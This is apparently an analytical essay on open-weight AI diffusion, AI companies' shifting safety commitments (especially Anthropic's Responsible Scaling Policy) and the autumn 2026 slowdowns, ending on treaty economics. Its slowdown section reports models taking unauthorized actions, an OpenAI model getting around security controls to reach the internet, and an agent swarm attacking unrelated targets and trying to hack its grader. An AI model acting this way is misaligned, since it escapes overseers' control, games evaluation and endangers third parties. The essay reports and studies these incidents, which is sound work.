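Download counts are a poor measure of danger, because about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of small models. They can also be a poor measure of use, because testing software may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company may download a large one once and serve it to millions of customers.

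Derivatives, which are models made by adapting a published one, are better evidence of influence. They start with the original model's strengths and flaws, including whatever safeguards it has or lacks. Chinese models were the basis for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. The totals are again uncertain. The Chinese company Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives, but Hugging Face counted 151,448, according to Constellation Research.

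The most quoted figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. Chu (2026) reports in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that OpenRouter's customers used 172 trillion tokens in one week of October 2026. Chinese models accounted for 87 trillion and American ones for 19 trillion. The other 66 trillion are unassigned, and if they all belonged to American models, the two countries would be almost level.

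OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Chinese models processed 119 trillion tokens there in a week of November, or 17 trillion a day, while daily use within China is over 500 trillion, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Longpre and colleagues chose not to rely on OpenRouter because its customers and selection of models are unrepresentative. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reports that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for web developers.

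Developers of closed models still collect most of the revenue. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, and they report that open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy. The difference in price roughly explains why closed models' share of revenue is higher than their share of usage. If closed models do 80 units of work at a price of 6 and open models do 20 units at a price of 1, closed developers earn 480 of the 500 units of revenue, or 96%.

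This could change as customers move routine work to cheaper models. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Even then, closed developers would keep 24% of revenue if they charged six times as much per query, and 72% if they charged fifty times as much, the largest price difference Axios mentions. Closed developers' revenue has also been growing quickly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's at more than $65 billion a year in August.

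The spread of open models has not yet deprived careful developers of the revenue they need to stay at the frontier, but these developers are losing ground in setting the standards that everyone else builds on. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how wide adoption of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which attract more users. This can give influence even to a developer that earns little.

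### Who counts as a non-adopter

These counts group developers by country or by whether their weights are open, and neither grouping matches which developers have accepted safety limits.

OpenAI has a safety framework but published the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to estimate what a hostile user might achieve. The retrained model stayed below the framework's high-risk level. This tests an open model better than checking whether the original version refuses harmful requests.

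In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would not release a model it judged to be high risk. The company had been the leading American publisher of open models, but Epoch lists Meta's 2026 model Muse Spark as closed.

Mistral, a French company, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the international safety commitments that governments announced in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks, but neither company was among the twelve that had done so by late 2025. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

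In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed industry commitments to test their models for dangers, protect data and be more transparent. DeepSeek later published a safety evaluation of its R1 model, rating it moderately safe without additional filters. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a family of open models that detect harmful requests and answers. Companies that use Qwen can add such a filter, but criminals will leave it out.

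The models' behavior only partly reflects these documents. CAISI described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

Companies' safety grades also only partly follow the split between open and closed models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). On a scale from 0 to 4, DeepSeek scored 0.47 and Mistral 0.33, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports. Both failed, but so did xAI, whose main models are closed and which scored lower than Alibaba and Z.ai. The index relies on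 public information and what companies tell the graders, so a company that tests its models carefully but discloses little will get a low grade.

| | OpenAI | Meta | Mistral | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps control of every model it releases | No | No | No | No | No |
| Has signed a general safety pledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Had published a framework for severe risks by late 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
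| Passed the July 2026 index | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

All five companies count as non-adopters if the limit is keeping control of models after release, but none does if signing a general pledge is enough. The published framework is the most useful dividing line here, because it is the commitment that Anthropic and its followers share. Some developers have also had little chance to join a voluntary scheme. The White House has one for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

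### The case for openness

Publishing weights can be a form of restraint, because the developer gives up power over its users. Mistral argues that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on concentrated power. Someone who mainly fears that a few companies or governments will control everyone's AI could reasonably say that the closed developers are the ones not practicing restraint.

AISI, which studies the dangers, also lists several benefits of openness. Users can run an open model without sending private data to its developer, and can adapt it to their own needs. The developer cannot change it or take it away. Some safety research requires the weights, and AISI's own staff use them. In Singapore, a national AI programme used Alibaba's Qwen to build a model for South-East Asian languages, which a small country would have struggled to train from scratch.

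However, published weights do not make a model fully open to inspection. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from about 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. When the training data isn't available, outsiders can still test how a model behaves, but they are much less likely to find out why.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic at the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about different defenders. A software company with skilled staff can use a new model immediately, while a hospital has to wait for its suppliers.

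### Does open diffusion make closed restraint pointless?

If anyone can soon download what a careful developer refuses to release, its refusal may seem to achieve nothing. This argument has five premises:

1. Open developers soon match whatever closed developers withhold.
2. At least one of them publishes the result.
3. People who want to cause harm can do it with the open model.
4. A delay of a few months does not reduce the harm.
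5. The closed developer's restraint has no other benefit.

The record since 2023 supports the claim that open developers catch up quickly. Closed developers could still slow them down by withholding their models if open models depended on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. But Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, judges that distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3.

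The past lag may not continue, though. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Chinese developers also have much less computing power than American ones.

So far, at least one developer has always been willing to publish its model's weights, and one is enough, as with the careless laboratory in the earlier example. But a company that publishes its best model gives away something it could sell, which may eventually end the practice even without safety commitments. Meta has already stopped publishing the weights of its leading model, and Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as closed too. Moonshot and Amazon were still publishing theirs in November and December 2026.

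People can do harm with a model that is several months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Tests of Kimi K3 showed that the most difficult attacks still required the strongest closed models. If most of the harm depends on those models, their developers' restraint prevents most of it while open-weight models lag behind.

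How much the lag matters also depends on the type of harm. In hacking, defenders can use a stronger closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with an open model discover them. A better closed model offers much less protection against an engineered pathogen, because people cannot be patched like software. Once an open model can help someone make such a pathogen, it remains dangerous however far ahead the closed models are.

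The premise about delay is the weakest for hacking. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. If an open model arrives after four months, 25% are still vulnerable, but after seven months only 9% are. In this invented example, the longer delay leaves almost two thirds fewer targets. But defenders need access to the closed model during that time, so a developer that withholds it from everyone gives up much of this benefit.

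Restraint also protects against dangers that open models do not create. Safety frameworks cover how a company guards its weights against theft, how much it lets a model do without supervision, and whether it continues training when its safeguards are inadequate. These limits matter even for models the company never releases. If a company's most advanced model might escape its control, that is no less dangerous because anyone can download a weaker model.

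The argument is therefore strongest against permanently keeping a capability from the public. It is much weaker against delaying a release so that defenders can prepare, or against limiting how a company handles its own models. Developers may still find it persuasive when deciding what to release. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that the model was only slightly more capable in biology than the open models people could already download.

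## AI companies' safety commitments under competition

OpenAI defended gpt-oss on the basis of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. A limit on marginal risk loosens when rivals become less careful. A company can avoid this by limiting a model's total risk, whatever else is on the market. Between 2023 and 2026 Anthropic moved from limiting total risk towards limiting marginal risk. It published every version of its policy, so anyone can trace the change clause by clause.

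### From a pause pledge to a recommendation

Anthropic based its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause development and release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate protections were in place.

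Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", but ordinary competition would not have qualified. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic's example was a situation where a bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help prevent it.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception into a clause about competitors. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if a rival had merely passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also invest in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, but it made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

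Anthropic also reduced some of its other requirements in these years, according to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

- In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one.
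- In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and none of the reasons involved competitors. It said, for instance, that the three-month interval had pushed teams into testing often instead of testing well. That change sounds sensible. The change on insiders is harder to judge, because Anthropic made it in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, and a company has the most reason to relax a requirement just before it takes effect.

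The pause pledge lasted until February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promised to set public safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". Security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model became a recommendation, which Anthropic said it could not promise to follow alone.

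Competition was not the only reason for the change. Anthropic said in its announcement that its thresholds had turned out to be hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic also cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security "currently not possible" for a company to achieve without government help. A promise to pause until it met that standard might have meant pausing indefinitely, even with no rivals.

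### The three competitor scenarios

Some of the dropped commitments remain in conditional form. Appendix A of version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, describes three situations in which rivals' conduct would require Anthropic to do more.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
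| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise holds only while the company is ahead. This is close to the model by Armstrong et al., in which the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be.

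The first two scenarios also do not cover a case in which Anthropic is level with two rivals, one of them careless. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and not every competitor would be safe. Models of technology races describe this situation, and it is the one in which a promise to delay would require the greatest sacrifice. Anthropic does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but the company would make that decision at the time.

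Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, whereas under the new one it starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The kind of clause matters even when two developers are equally willing to match each other in both cases. With the old kind, both start with strong safeguards and keep them unless one sees the other weaken its own. With the new kind, both start with weaker safeguards and wait for evidence that the other has improved. If neither can see what the other does internally, each stays where it started. The two copying strategies in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment differed in the same way, with one opening with a safe move and the other with an unsafe one.

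Anthropic sets a high bar for calling a model "highly capable". The model must cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. That threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. For example, if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double speed.

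In a share prospectus amendment dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this claim on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to an unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times by July.

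The appendix may already be relevant, but Anthropic was most likely between the two scenarios, so neither promise to delay seems to apply. In September, Amodei wrote that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry, which makes it hard to argue that no competitor is close. He also described a serious failure of control at OpenAI, so Anthropic could hardly claim strong evidence that every competitor was safe.

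### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta promised

Other leading developers also made their limits depend on what rivals did, but in different ways. The table compares the versions three of them published in the first half of 2025.

| Company | When rivals matter | Effect on the company's limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under several conditions |
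| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind may not adopt some of the measures in its framework |
| Meta | Existing tools already make the same harm possible | The model may not count as reaching Meta's most serious risk level |

The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is the most carefully limited. Before lowering a requirement, the company must confirm that the rival's release has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. This last condition prevents a downward spiral because the least careful company can never use the clause, though standards could still fall to just above that company's.

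Google DeepMind reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer adopts them. In its framework of February 2025, the company recommended these safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later.

Meta included a comparison with other developers in its definition of the highest risk level, at which it would stop development. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. As other developers' tools become more dangerous, fewer of Meta's models meet that condition, so Meta never has to announce that it is lowering a limit. This makes the clause the hardest of the three for outsiders to monitor, even if Meta applies it honestly.

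### How marginal risk can ratchet

Suppose every company promises not to release a model more than 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available. If that model poses 100 units of risk, the next may pose 105, and the one after that 110.25. By the fifth release the accepted level is 127.6, and nobody has broken the rule. After fifteen releases it has more than doubled. If the companies had measured every release against the original 100, the limit would have stayed at 105.

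The riskiest available model sets the accepted level of risk, so releasing a riskier model raises that level, but releasing a safer one does not lower it. Withdrawing the riskiest model would lower it, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it.

Marginal risk is also easy to misjudge when companies predict each other's behaviour. Suppose two companies have similar models, and whichever is released first would create 10 units of danger, while the second would add none. If each company expects the other to release, each estimates its own marginal risk as zero. Both then release their models, and neither takes responsibility for the 10 units.

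Judging a model by how much risk it adds to that of rivals' models makes more sense for some dangers than for others. A criminal needs only one model, so a second with the same abilities may add little to the risk of misuse. But the risk of losing control grows with each model. If two models each have an independent 2% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is 3.96%, compared with 2% for one model alone. The second model adds nearly its full 2%, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason for its developer to be careless too.

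Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, accept that developers may take rivals into account, because they think the collective action problem is real. Their praise and criticism of version 3.0 imply some conditions for doing it defensibly:

- The company says openly that its limits depend on its rivals.
- It reports total risk as well as marginal risk.
- Senior people beyond its executives approve the decision.
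- Outsiders can check its reasoning.
- It campaigns for rules that would bind everyone.

Anthropic meets the first three on paper. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board must approve the risk report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The company must also say so when it considers a model's total risk significant.

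Anthropic does less well on the other two. Its policy requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for a review. Anthropic must describe its efforts to encourage regulation, but Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that those efforts fell short of what the company's own argument called for.

### A broken promise or an honest correction?

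Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that its biggest change was to move away from an implied promise to pause alone. As Williams and Freund summarise his defence, the ASL-3 safeguards had taken great effort, the highest level of security was not yet possible, and sufficient regulation did not look likely. Under the old policy, Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

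Events in November fit this last argument. Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research after it had removed the pause that might have followed. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. If the new policy did make the company more candid, it was partly because the declaration no longer obliged it to stop.

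Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third, partly because the second would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use its decision as an excuse.

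Critics consider Anthropic's revision of its safety commitments a broken promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. A footnote had made those commitments conditional since 2024, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding and did not correct them.

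Anthropic also strengthened the critics' case when it acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It did not invoke the exception to justify the change, but replaced the promise while it was still in force. Everyone could have read the exception in advance, so replacing the promise gives people less reason to rely on the new policy's promises than using the exception would have.

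Companies besides Anthropic also retreated. The July 2026 *AI Safety Index* found that four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. This fits Williams and Freund's fear of imitation, but the companies may also have been responding to the same pressures as Anthropic. Neither explanation requires that any of them was losing market share.

Anthropic still has one absolute limit, though it is not in the policy. Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gave no test for this, so outsiders cannot tell when the promise should apply.

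### The slowdowns of autumn 2026

A few months after the index appeared, the same companies began to slow down, at first in response to accidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work. Anthropic's incidents involved models being tested without their normal hacking safeguards. In one case, an outside company had set up the test incorrectly, leaving the model with internet access.

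OpenAI delayed training in September for a similar reason. According to Lotz, an internal model had got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

Employees had also been pressing for restraint. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. Roon, a popular commentator on AI, called the pauses a possible success but hoped that companies would act before an incident next time.

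The incidents make these early pauses weak evidence of voluntary restraint. A company that has lost control of a model has good self-interested reasons to stop and repair its security.

Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

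His plan had three steps, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which was to admit outside evaluators. The second was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He warned that some such agreements would be legally difficult without government support. The third was an understanding with authoritarian governments, including China's. Leaders of rival companies endorsed the call, but this committed them to little, because the steps that would slow everyone down required agreements that did not exist.

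The White House then supported part of the plan in a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his evaluators.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

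Anthropic went further at the end of November, delaying pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, from November until at least January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, it is better evidence of restraint than the September pauses.

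The company also began an experiment in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable.

| Measure | Who is bound | For how long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's partial training pause | Some of its teams | Until they met security criteria | OpenAI also paused some training |
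| OpenAI's training delay, September | OpenAI | About six weeks, by one outside estimate | Anthropic delayed its own next model in November |
| Amodei's call, 12 September | Anthropic, on outside evaluators only | Indefinitely | Their leaders endorsed the call |
| White House accord | Nobody by law | As long as companies choose | The accord asks them all to take similar steps |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Its signatories, by their own declaration | No deadlines | OpenAI and Microsoft signed, Google and Meta did not |
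| Anthropic's training delay, November | Anthropic | At least six weeks | OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Two weeks after each frontier model | As above |

### How much was Anthropic giving up?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". He argued that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led an American rival by three months, six weeks would use up about half of that lead. It would use up 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers. A company could delay four to eight times before losing that longer lead, assuming that the Chinese developers kept the same pace and each delay set the company back the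 full six weeks.

A voluntary pause may be less of a sacrifice than it appears. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and be using its computers for the next stage of their development, which would make the delay part of a normal cycle. Others replied that reassigning staff was a real sacrifice, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

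The 14-day wait sets research back by much less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the old model in the meantime. If a new model lets them work 20% faster, they do 14 days' work during the wait instead of 16.8, and can make up the missing 2.8 days' work in about two and a third days with the new model. If a new model doubled their speed, the wait would set them back by seven days. So the rule is mild now, but would become more demanding if AI began to accelerate research dramatically, which is when Amodei wants a speed limit.

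In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's October prospectus as saying that it would admit evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. He also concluded that Anthropic's central business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. A month later, Anthropic went further than it had led investors to expect when it unilaterally delayed its next model and took a small step to slow that plan.

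### What the sceptics say about motive

The harshest critics think Anthropic's caution is a form of marketing. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared in November, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that would benefit it. Its signatories range from the psychologist Steven Pinker to Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI. The signatories with interests of their own include a co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

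The same month, Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised similar criticism. In July the institute had given Anthropic the best grade of any company in its safety index. These judgements are compatible because the index compares companies with each other, while the critics asked whether Anthropic is safe at all. Marginal and total risk differ in the same way.

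The timing of the delay supports more than one explanation. Anthropic announced it eleven days after its shares began trading, too late to attract buyers to the initial public offering. But Amodei used the same essay to set out what he wanted from AI legislation, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the delay would end around the time a new Congress took office. The charge of self-serving lobbying also has some support. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a draft bill that leaked from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also credits Anthropic with taking bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifice.

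A more sympathetic commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that Anthropic's refusal to stop alone makes sense given what Amodei believes. Suppose Amodei thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic wins the race and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of winning, staying in the race makes the overall chance of a good outcome 70%, while dropping out makes it 60%.

Every developer can reason this way. If OpenAI's leaders believe the same thing about themselves, they will also stay in, and each company will see the other as the reason it cannot stop. Both might prefer to slow down together, which could raise the chance of success to, say, 85% whoever came first. This is the collective action problem again, even though both companies sincerely want a good outcome.

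For the same reason, Anthropic's sincerity matters less than whether it did what it announced. The evaluators it has promised to admit could check whether it moved the staff and computers to other work.

### Does restraint cost growth?

Amodei has long argued that competition need not defeat voluntary restraint. In what he calls the "race to the top", a careful company succeeds and its rivals copy it. His main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

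If restraint attracts enough good staff to offset its disadvantages, the premise that it slows growth is wrong. Amodei admits, though, that while a company can more easily get others to follow its example when it is in the lead, getting ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. Anthropic says that its policy led it to build filters that block dangerous biological content, and that some other companies now use similar ones. It was also able to put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone at a reasonable cost. But rivals copy a practice most easily when it requires little sacrifice. A pledge to pause requires almost none until a model reaches the threshold, so the spread of such pledges is little evidence of whether an actual pause would spread too. By July 2026, with the thresholds closer, companies were weakening these pledges.

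Anthropic's growth at least shows that a company can publish safety limits and prosper. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that its revenue had been growing at an annualised rate of 80 times, equivalent to tripling every three months, and that investors valued it above OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that growth slowed in the third quarter but that the company was profitable, with $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Its shares began trading on 19 November and closed the day valuing it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

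Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the clearest case of restraint losing the company business. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026, it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that, as The Next Web notes, the government typically reserves for foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

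Even if Anthropic had received the contract's full $200 million in one year, that would have been only about 0.3% of the $65 billion annual revenue it had reached by August. The label could do more damage, because it can discourage other agencies and the many companies that work for the military from using Claude. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the dispute among the risks Anthropic disclosed to investors. The refusal also won Anthropic some customers, and Claude's phone app went to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend.

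A powerful customer punished Anthropic for having a limit. Darwin's argument predicts a different kind of loss, in which a less restrained rival wins the contract with a cheaper or better product. A government that can do this can put restrained companies at a disadvantage even in a market where most customers like restraint. A rival that accepts the government's terms gains from the punishment as well as from the contract.

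### One company's success

Anthropic's success does not show whether restraint slows growth, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without its limits. It sold models that customers wanted, especially for programming, and raised $141 billion from investors. Those advantages could have outweighed any growth it lost through restraint. For example, a company that would otherwise have doubled its revenue in a year would still have grown by 90% if restraint took 10 percentage points off its growth rate.

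Most of the growth also came before restraint required much sacrifice. Anthropic had its pause pledge from 2023 until February 2026, but the pledge never forced it to pause. Its revenue over that period therefore reflects the effect of making the pledge, but doesn't show what happens when keeping it requires a major sacrifice. The Pentagon dispute and the November delay are better tests, though the effects of the delay will only start to show in 2027.

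Wealth may also make restraint easier. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October. A company with that much money can survive delaying a model for six weeks, while a poorer one might lose its next round of funding. If wealth does make restraint easier, careful companies will tend to be rich even if restraint costs them money.

Safety limits may stop being an advantage once several companies adopt them. If a fifth of customers insist on a careful supplier, the only careful company gets a 20% share. If four others copy its limits and the five split those customers evenly, each gets 4%. The race to the top depends on this copying, which would use up the advantage that made the first company worth copying. Amodei's argument avoids this problem only if demand for careful suppliers grows as more of them appear, or if customers and staff come to avoid careless ones.

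A fair test would need several companies that accepted a costly limit at different times, and similar companies that did not. Researchers could then compare their revenue, hiring and technical position before and after. The events of autumn 2026 allow only the start of such a test, because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within three months of each other and for different reasons.

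## Making it costly to stay outside

If restraint slows adopters, they can try to slow outsiders too. They can refuse to trade with outsiders, tax their goods, set conditions for selling in a rich market, or withhold a component that outsiders cannot make. Any of these can shrink the gap in growth. Whether outsiders also adopt the limit depends on whether doing so would free them from the penalty.

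### Why agreements without penalties stay small

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett works out what happens when a treaty has no such penalties. He assumes that every member keeps its word but that nobody can make a country join. In one of his examples, five identical countries can each cut pollution. A country that makes the cut loses 4 units, but all five countries, including that one, gain 3 units each. A country that acts alone therefore has a net loss of 1 unit, while the other four gain 12 between them.

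| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 55 |

The treaty ends up with two members. If one left, the other would lose by cutting alone and would stop, so the country that left would get 0 instead of 2. A third member would gain by leaving. The other two would keep cutting because they would still benefit, and the country that left would get 6 instead of 5.

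A large treaty can hold together only if the loss of a single member would make the rest give up. Barrett gives an example with 150 countries in which a cut costs the country making it 149 units and gives every country 1. If all of them cut, each spends 149 to get 150. If one leaves, the others merely break even, so their threat to stop cutting is believable. Every country therefore stays in, but gains less than 1% of what it spends. Agreements that rely on self-interest tend to be either small, like the treaty with two members, or shallow, like this one.

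Real countries differ in size, and a large one has more reason to act alone because it keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts. But the example shows why honest members can fall behind, since with two members, outsiders get three times as much as members do.

A modest penalty for staying outside would change the result. Once two countries belong, an outsider loses 1 unit by joining, so a fixed penalty of more than 1 brings in all five, and then no country has to be penalized. If each member can instead inflict a loss of only 0.4 on an outsider, two members inflict 0.8, which is too little, but three inflict 1.2, which is enough to attract the fourth country and then the fifth. Such a treaty grows by itself once it has three members, but it may never reach three.

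### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, had a penalty of this kind. Governments adopted it in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and sprays. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, 46 countries ratified it at first, including the main producers. The OECD counted 163 about a decade later, and every country had joined by 2009.

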